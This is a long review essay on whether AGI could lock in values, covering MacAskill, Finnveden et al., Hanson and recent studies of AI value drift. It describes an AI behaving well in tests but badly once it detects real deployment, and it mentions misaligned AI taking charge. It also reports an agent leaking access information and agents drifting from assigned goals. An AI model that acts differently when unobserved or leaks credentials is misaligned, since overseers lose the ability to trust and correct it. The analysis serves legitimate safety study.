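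A sufficiently conservative institution might accept limits on its thinking to keep its values unchanged. An institution that wanted to apply its values wisely in new circumstances would find this much harder to accept, because it would need some of the thinking it had to give up. *AGI and Lock-in* also leaves open the possibility that all institutions that take philosophy seriously would end up behaving in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could preserve a wide variety of values.

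Testing has a similar gap. An AI system could behave well in every test and badly only when it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, and conclude that it was not in a test. The institution could supervise systems whenever such an input appeared, or use tools that reveal their goals directly. It is uncertain whether such tools would be good enough, though Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

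### How confident are they?

They think their arguments about preserving information and resisting outside disruption are solid. They are less sure that an institution could give AI systems the intended values and then stop those values from drifting. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. On balance, they think an institution could probably get rid of any internal drift it wanted to.

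They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Over trillions of years, it would have to travel through space and cope with physical events that nobody can yet predict, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they think their arguments fairly robustly support a more modest probability of at least 20 percent.

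These are probabilities that someone could do it if they had the technology and wanted to. Finnveden and his co-authors stress that whether anyone will do it is a separate question, and allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. So the 20 percent figure cannot be compared with MacAskill's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that lock-in will actually happen this century.

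Giving AI systems the right values is known as the alignment problem, and it is unsolved. An institution that wants stability might need to solve only an easier version of it. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people. They could be slow and expensive if the institution could ban faster rivals, and their values would only have to be close to those of its founders. If people build AGI without solving the problem, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than human debate about values continuing as before.

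### People who preserve their own values

People may be able to make their values last without an elaborate institution. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes three other technologies they could use.

One way AI could keep values unchanged is by letting the people who hold them live much longer. Until now, death has removed even the most powerful people and their views. AI could speed up medical research enough to stop ageing, or people could continue as digital minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But the copies might not get along, since each might want to be in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursues its own happiness.

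People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supports the regime, without having to spy on anyone. Values could also get stuck without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work similarly, since generational replacement explains part of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage. If it does, a society that gives every new mind the society's existing moral views could stop that progress while believing it was just raising its children well.

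The third technology would let people alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. Today people can alter their preferences only clumsily, for example by changing their friends, meditating or taking drugs. A digital person could edit the code that produces a belief, and advances in neuroscience might eventually allow something similar in biological brains. A religious believer could choose to be certain forever. A party loyalist could prove their devotion by making it permanent, and ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views that their community finds repugnant. Some choices would also remove any reason to undo them later, as when somebody chooses to obey a religious teacher and to want to go on obeying.

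A long life does not by itself keep a person's values the same, because they can still change their mind. It matters more when combined with self-modification, which could make them unable to do so. But self-modification affects the wider world for a long time only if the people who use it also keep power that long.

### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to produce stable values. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lives. Computer software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots", and people keep changing what it does. Hanson also has doubts about what he calls value modularity, the idea that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that nothing else disturbs.

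The example of firms is weaker evidence against lasting AI values than it seems. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that firms do age, as their founders leave and their trade secrets get lost or diluted. A firm's values change largely because its people do, and an institution staffed by copies of one mind would avoid this source of change. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several reasons why an individual's values change, including hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. AI systems need not get hungry or old, and their developers could perhaps train them to ignore social pressure. But they would still have to take in new information, which could change their values.

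Software is a better example for Hanson. Old programs usually stop working even though their code hasn't changed, because the computers and other programs around them have. Someone who stored a program with a simulation of its original computer could still run it perfectly, and consulting a reset copy is a bit like that. But the copy would have to apply its values to a changed world. Suppose the founders cared about democracy, and thousands of years later most voters are digital minds that can copy themselves overnight. The founders may never have considered whether each duplicate should get a vote, and two faithful reset copies with different briefings could give different answers. Neither answer would clearly be a change of values, but many such decisions could together take the institution far from anything its founders would recognise.

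So Hanson is right that immortality alone would not keep values fixed, which weakens the argument from long lives. His point is less of a problem for the proposal to use reset copies, since the resets are meant to correct for the way minds drift. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also treat aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise secure lock-in. But a billion years is far longer than the few million years they require for value lock-in.

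### Do the values of today's AI systems stay the same?

Today's AI systems are a poor model for an institution designed to last a million years, but they are the only available evidence about how artificial minds behave. Recent research suggests that their values do not stay the same by default. Training changes them, and the contents of a long task or conversation can too. The research gives more support to the idea of freezing a system and resetting it often, which removes most of these sources of change.

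*VISA* (2026) lends some support to Hanson's doubts about modularity. It reports that a language model's measured values shifted sharply after further training on a dataset of factual knowledge, although nobody had intended to change them. If facts and values are entangled like this in AGI too, an institution could not assume that its AI systems would keep their principles after learning new science.

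The effect of further training on a model's values depends on the method. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers, largely set the models' values, often very early. In one model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. The next stage, which usually trains a model to prefer one of two answers, changed the values much less because the two answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values. When the researchers used pairs with clearly different values, this stage could shift the model's values too.

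Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove values that a model already had. They made eleven versions of a model, which ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats on survey questions that divide the parties. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions brought every version back to the middle. Training on pairs of answers was less effective, and moved the most partisan versions only when a clear majority of the opinions opposed theirs. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, no mix of opinions brought certain versions back.

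Repeated training in one direction also seemed to entrench a model's values. When two successive stages had both left a model leaning Republican, an intervention called "override", which involved no retraining, flipped only 2 percent of its answers. It flipped 58 percent for models that were neutral after both stages. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve values, but plain fine-tuning still changed them, so whoever controls the training can replace them.

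AI agents can also change without retraining if they can rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools as they learn from experience. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents on ordinary office and household tasks with otherwise identical agents that could not update themselves. The updating agents usually completed more tasks, but some of the lessons they had learned caused harm later. One agent disclosed access information unnecessarily after feedback on an earlier task had led it to adopt a rule that was too broad. The researchers deliberately searched for cases where the updating agent failed and its twin did not, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often. They also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning could prevent some of the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

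Even an agent that learns nothing permanently can drift from its goal during a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated agents that had to pursue an assigned goal, and all of them tended to drift more over long tasks and under pressure to do something else. Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to its goal almost perfectly.

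The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them its full history. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the experiments. Resetting a system removes what it has picked up, but a fresh copy that reads the records of a corrupted predecessor may pick it up again, so an institution would need to be careful about who writes the new copy's briefing. These experiments tested goals assigned in an instruction, though, and a model's deeper values might be more or less stable.

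Some subjects seem to cause more drift than others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant character during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It moved little when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing philosophy, including whether AI systems are self-aware. An institution that wanted stable AI systems might therefore be tempted to keep them away from philosophy, as *AGI and Lock-in* anticipates. However, a change of character is not necessarily a change of values, and each new conversation starts from the original model.

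Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared among the stated values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. This core of values lasted even through a GPT-4o run of 101 versions.

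That result has important limits. In 22 of the runs, the model dropped words for at least one of four core values along the way. More importantly, Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. When he compared answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, a judge could not reliably prefer either version for any of the 20, so the values may have survived a hundred rewrites mainly because the rewrites did very little. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout, whereas MacAskill worries about people who can alter the mind that makes the next alteration, which is a much deeper change.

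### Would voting help today's systems?

Voting could remove some of the inconsistency in current models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times. The models were highly consistent in mathematics, but they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions about which emoji fit a tweet. Although choosing an emoji isn't a moral decision, the result shows that identical copies of a model can disagree on a matter of judgment. If the disagreement is random, a majority vote will be steadier than a single answer.

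Other errors all go in the same direction, so taking a vote among copies of a model would just confirm them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers had models play people with particular values, based on profiles from the World Values Survey, through a series of conversations. Few of these characters drifted much. With GPT-4o, 1.9 percent did by the stricter of two measures. But the models struggled to preserve moderate profiles, many of which moved towards traditional values and an emphasis on security and survival.

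AI systems can also pass their leanings on to their successors. Liu and colleagues used their partisan models to train smaller ones through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. The students picked up the political preferences even when the training material contained no explicit questions about opinions. This could help someone design successors that share their values, but it could also spread an unnoticed flaw to every system in an institution, including those meant to check the others.

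## Would anyone gain the power to fix values, and use it?

Even an institution that preserved its founders' values perfectly would have to stay in power to fix them in place. No government has lasted for anything like a million years, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why a future one would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond in *AGI and Lock-in* by looking at what has brought governments down. They name four causes, without claiming that the list is complete: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and internal rebellion.

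Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan had almost completely given up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI alone doesn't stop outsiders from forcing change. Somebody would also have to unite the world, or most of it, under one authority. Finnveden and his co-authors argue only that people could do this if enough of the world wanted to. They add that the technology to run a world government is fairly recent, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about the future.

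New technology can change which values succeed. Farming let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Inventions would stop having such effects at technological maturity, when nothing major is left to invent. That could happen earlier if one coalition were already so strong that no invention would let a weak faction overtake it. But AGI would itself be a new technology, and probably a more disruptive one than printing, so a regime would have to survive that disruption before it could benefit from the later stability.

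Rebellions succeed when soldiers and security forces join or tolerate them, or when the rebels defeat the regime's supporters. An army of loyal AI systems would prevent the first kind of rebellion, and a large enough advantage in power would prevent the second. The regime would also have to watch people. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year.

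Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution could probably manage with much less. It would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one.

### How much do leaders' deaths matter?

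The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism, published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan as saying that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed the system.

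Caplan thinks free neighbours make succession harder, because a regime needs new leaders who still believe in its system. Future leaders have to learn about the outside world, or their country will fall dangerously far behind, but what they learn can destroy their faith. Soviet party members could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would remove the comparison, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger.

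Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found a much smaller effect when he modelled how leaders lose power. He estimated that dictators who didn't age would rule about four years longer than the average of roughly twelve (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. That risk falls as he gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by members of their own circle.

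The two men disagree sharply about Stalin, who had a programme to make himself immortal. Caplan put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his actual death, at 80 percent. A ruler with a constant yearly risk of losing power and an expected 16 years in office would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 65. Stalin's risk was presumably well below average because he had already killed most of his rivals, but Caplan's figure would require a risk of about 1 in 300 per year.

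Sandberg's result is reassuring about today's dictators, but less so about dictators with AGI. He estimated the effect of ending ageing while dictators still had scheming colleagues. If loyal AI systems replaced those colleagues, old age would become one of the few things left that could end a dictator's rule, so abolishing it would matter far more. An average can also hide the cases that matter most here. If 2 percent of dictators gained 200 years each and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. And Caplan is mostly interested in what a regime does after its leader has gone, which a model of time in office doesn't measure.

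The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. His possible explanations include longer lives and better strategies for keeping power. If better strategies account for much of the increase, dictators have been learning to hold off rivals without AGI.

### Dominance, defence and technological maturity

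In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes two ways that outsiders could stop being a source of change. One is that a single country, company, alliance or world government becomes dominant, which would largely end competition between countries and ideologies. A global dictator could still hand over power or reconsider their values, but MacAskill considers this unlikely, partly because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. He also expects people who seek such power to be unusually likely to have traits such as sadism and narcissism.

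The other way is for defence to become much easier than attack. Several powers could then coexist indefinitely because none of them could conquer another. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, so MacAskill adds that defence would have to keep its advantage up to and including technological maturity, after which nobody could invent a new way to attack.

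He thinks space might provide such conditions. If defenders can easily hold a star system, whoever settles it first can keep it, and the initial division of the galaxy could last. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg explains why distance might help defenders. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. A planet can't move out of the way, though, so the advantage may be greater for ships than for settled worlds.

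Strong defences alone would fix borders but not values. A democracy that nobody could invade might keep arguing about ethics for a million years. For values to become fixed, each power would also have to prevent them from changing within its borders, and a dominant power would have to do so everywhere.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Nobody would need to arrange all of this at once. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably stay in power for only 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a regime could spread the effort of securing stability over centuries, learn to build more reliable AI along the way, and put off deciding which values to preserve.

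Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. A regime with a 90 percent chance of surviving each period has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chances of survival are 90 percent, 95 percent, 97.5 percent and so on. Multiply all of them together, without end, and the result is about 81 percent. It isn't enough for the risk merely to keep falling:

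| Risk of losing power in successive periods | Chance of surviving 10 periods | Chance of surviving 1,000 periods | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 35% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | 74% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row the risk shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the regime is certain to fall eventually. A regime has any chance of lasting forever only if its risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

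A few million years is a less demanding target, and MacAskill's lengthening periods make it easier to reach. Seventeen periods that start at 10 years and double each time add up to about 1.3 million years. A regime that ran the same 10 percent risk in each would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving them all. But its annual risk would have to halve from each period to the next. Sandberg's model suggests that a dictator's risk falls in the early years, then levels off and rises. No government has yet shown that it can keep halving its risk, so the escape-velocity argument depends on AI making that possible.

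MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, even though the technology for permanent control doesn't exist yet. He suggests that even the US Founders may turn out to have done it. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have lasted, in modified form, while the country grew powerful. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and the resulting world order includes AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the Founders will have influenced the very long run in a direction they would have liked.

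The example shows how a modest early success could lead to a permanent one, but not that anyone can plan this. The Founders had no idea that AI was coming. Many other people have founded states that they hoped would last, and singling out the founders whose country might win an AI race two centuries later can make such success look easier to plan than it is. Any lock-in would also be mostly due to whoever controlled the AI, and they could choose other values.

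### Would they use it?

MacAskill's evidence that people would use the power to fix values comes mainly from history. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and required everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The English case shows that rulers wanted to fix their subjects' religion, but also that they could fail badly. Mary's policy hardly outlived her, which MacAskill would attribute to a lack of technology.

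Leaders who don't care about the distant future may still have reasons to take steps that could lead to fixed values. AGI could speed up invention and political conflict so much that people would live through centuries' worth of upheaval. Finnveden et al. suggest that leaders might have to make society much more stable just to keep their positions, or stay alive, for a normal lifetime. They would want measures such as inspections of important AI systems and a central way to enforce international agreements. Once these existed, making them last ten or a hundred times longer might take few extra resources, particularly in a very rich world. MacAskill asks why anyone who has secured power for a while should not secure it for a little longer, and notes that a democrat might think it reckless to leave a fascist takeover possible.

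These motives make it quite likely that people would try to entrench something, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would fix moral values in general. A government could permanently ban engineered plagues and still leave its citizens free to change their minds about animals, religion or the family. MacAskill suggests that a commitment to a few minimal norms could lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in, but he gives no example of this happening. Some entrenched rules also help values to change, such as constitutional protections for free speech.

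### Takeover or competition?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes. One is takeover, in which an immortal power with stable values comes to rule the world and forbids deviation. The other is competition, in which nobody rules, but the values that help their holders survive and multiply gradually become the most common. Hanson finds the takeover story unconvincing. He says that immortality doesn't lead to dominance, and that a world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. He also thinks MacAskill relies on "foom", a sudden takeover by one AI, which Hanson has long doubted will happen.

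MacAskill's later essay answers this question more fully than the book did. He argues that if AI systems improve AI research, growth could accelerate so steeply that a small lead soon becomes decisive. He expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than all the others. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly writes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that automating science a few months before anyone else could be like having a lead of several centuries.

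A slower economic boom might also give one country enough power to fix values. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar boom could take China or the United States from around 15 percent to, say, 95. But Assadi adds that several countries might boom at nearly the same time, and that wealth doesn't necessarily bring the ability to conquer. North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more than one-twentieth of South Korea's influence.

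Between countries, the size of the current lead depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". It reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by just 2.7 percent in March 2026. A small difference in scores can take months to make up, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, though only Stanford's show China ever in front. Stanford's index also counts 50 leading models from the United States and 30 from China, according to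 Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

The leads between firms are even shorter. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company that kept its strongest system to itself could be further ahead than they show.

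Computing power is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates, from incomplete data on chip ownership, that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their computing. The leading AI developers probably use less than half of the total, though, and competition among the five owners makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that all five are American, so a US government that took control of their data centres would have most of the world's AI computing power.

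None of this amounts to dominance, but it could become dominance if AI sped up research enough. At the ordinary pace of research, a seven-month lead would give the leader only seven months of extra progress. If AI made research 20 times faster as soon as the leader had it, the leader would gain almost 12 years of ordinary progress before its rival caught up. To gain three centuries, research would have to go about 500 times faster. Today's leads are therefore compatible with both Hanson's scepticism and MacAskill's worry, but they make a takeover unlikely without a very large acceleration or a way to stop rivals from copying or stealing the technology.

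If nobody takes over, competition may determine which values prevail. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", one that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to beat them in fights over territory. Digital minds that copied themselves and worked without rest might likewise displace those that cared about other things.

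Assadi thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defence could prevent this. Someone might give each of the three a 50 percent chance of failing to appear if the others don't appear either. They should then put the chance of having none of them at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, they should also give an evolutionary future at least that probability, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover.

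This route is awkward for MacAskill's argument. Competition could fix values as firmly as any dictator could. But if the fittest values win regardless of what people believe now, the outcome would be persistent without being contingent, and changing beliefs now would achieve very little. People would have to restrain the competition itself to influence the outcome.

MacAskill wants to limit competition between nations. He suggests, for example, international norms that stop any one country from becoming too populous, and he accepts that this involves a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks this is the most dangerous part of the book. He argues that a body strong enough to limit this competition could itself fix everyone's values, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a body than without one. This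 is a serious objection to MacAskill's remedy but a weaker one to his warning, because it presupposes that a central power could fix values.

Even meeting aliens, which Hanson expects in roughly a billion years, wouldn't necessarily end a lock-in. If settled territory is easy to defend, each civilisation could keep its own values within its borders.

### Does the argument assume world peace?

*AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill cites, describes what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers jointly created a lasting institution and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser objects that the danger would arise only after something close to world peace. He finds it utopian to expect this from great powers under the stress of climate change.

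He is right that such an agreement would be hard to reach, and Finnveden and his co-authors say that coordination is a much larger obstacle than cost. They hope AI could help, because rivals might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Assadi explains why that would be valuable. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the weaker country would have no guarantee that the stronger one, made even stronger by its new territory, wouldn't come back for the rest. A machine that neither side could corrupt would solve this problem by enforcing the division.

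Building such a machine with an enemy is harder, because the enemy could hide a way to cheat in it. A 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly while cheating. The winning program looked harmless to expert readers, but it would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. AI might become good at both finding and inventing such tricks.

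But agreement is only one way to create a dominant institution. Finnveden and his co-authors chose it to show that lock-in is feasible in at least one case, and they suspect that less would be enough. A country with a decisive lead in AI could impose its rule without anyone's consent. Schliesser himself observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest, which doesn't require peace beforehand. His objection therefore succeeds only against lock-in by treaty. It also makes the argument for lock-in harder to defend, because anyone who drops the peaceful route has to explain how a conqueror would deal with rivals that have nuclear weapons.

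### A supporter's doubts

Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He is fairly confident that advanced technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to keep track of what is happening. He is much less sure about competition between societies, since governments with digital populations could still attack one another. That competition might end if one power got far enough ahead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and kept to the deal, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. He doesn't claim that any of these will happen.

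He does think time favours lock-in. A society that opposes it has to keep doing so in every generation, while one that favours it may need only a few years to make it permanent. Likewise, any irreversible step, such as a nuclear war that kills everyone, is bound to happen eventually unless its yearly probability falls fast enough. A regime is bound to lose power eventually for the same reason, unless the risks to it fall fast enough. People who wanted to keep the future open could try to reduce the probability of lock-in that quickly, perhaps by building institutions that protect diversity and prevent anyone from gaining too much power.

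Karnofsky calls a future that stays open in this way "true dynamism", and contrasts it with deliberate lock-in and with a future that competition makes predictable. If all three are possible, he argues, establishing true dynamism would be one of the most consequential things people could do. Even if lock-in were impossible, he would still want people to give advanced AI far more attention, because they would have one chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But billions of years of unpredictable events would then follow, with nothing to protect whatever values people had passed on.

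## Are today's AI systems already narrowing moral views?

Values could also become fixed without anyone seizing power or intending it. People ask AI systems for advice and use them to write, and developers train new systems on what people write and which answers they prefer. If each round made people's views slightly more alike, they could eventually converge on views nobody had chosen. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that AI may have shaped human behaviour before anyone records it as training data.

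Such a loop would fix values only if AI changed what people think, the changes fed back into later AI systems, and the effect lasted. Researchers have good evidence that AI changes what people write and, in experiments, what they think. They know much less about whether these changes feed back into later AI systems or whether the effect lasts.

### How the loop could work

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop mathematically. In the model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement, which is right on average but imprecise. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own evidence.

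The trouble is double-counting. Someone who believes the number is 7 shifts the AI's report towards 7. They then read the report, mistake it for independent evidence, and become more confident. The AI then incorporates that extra confidence into what it reports to everyone else.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as exactly as reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Each trip around the loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by:

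(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade, new measurements correct old mistakes, and everyone reaches the right answer. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. At 1.1, the echo of an early measurement carries about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips. The group becomes certain of a value close to what its earliest measurements suggested, and it has no chance of settling on exactly the right one. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at 1.1, and all of them converged on a wrong value.

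With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough for the group to get stuck, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, though they admit that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. For example, if the AI simply averages its users, each of them gets a weight of 1/(N − 1). The formula then reduces to λ₂, so the group gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Many people might trust it that much on tax law, but probably fewer would on abortion.

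The result also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. If the errors in thousands of early measurements average out, the group could get stuck very close to the truth. The model assumes a question with a correct answer and a steady supply of new evidence. "Lock-in" here means that a population becomes confident of a false belief, which is narrower than value lock-in. Moral questions may have no equivalent of measurements that could correct people's beliefs, in which case a group could get stuck more easily than the model suggests.

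### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next ran the loop with AI systems playing the people. They took 100 copies of a small OpenAI model and gave them opinions based on posts in a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarised everyone's opinions, and the 100 copies updated their views after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. For example, the copies began in two opposing camps on the legacy of the late Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were in the same camp.

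The characters were told how far to trust the summary and never received new evidence. In a different simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI instructed to be neutral pulled groups from extreme views towards the middle. So the two simulations differ on where opinion ends up. Both also use language models to imitate people, and real people may be more stubborn.

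For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with the models behind ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts that came up and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis kept only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both:

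diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) / log(tree size)

The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If a tree held a million concepts and every pair being scored shared a branch of a thousand, the score would be 0.5.

On this measure, the diversity of people's messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, but it rose for the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence better supported a more specific prediction, that if models absorb people's views and feed them back, diversity should start falling faster when a newly trained version arrives. The trend turned downwards at all three updates that could be studied. When the heaviest 1 percent of users were followed individually, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed (p = 0.07).

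A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could other things. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. A more basic problem is that the data show what people talked about, not what they believed. Someone who discussed abortion every day for a year would score low on diversity even if they changed their mind twice.

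### Does AI make people's writing more alike?

The evidence is stronger for writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from each person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time.

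About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. With AI, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also came across as more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. One reason is that AI changed weak writing most. It made the least confident writers seem far more confident and hardly affected those who already seemed confident.

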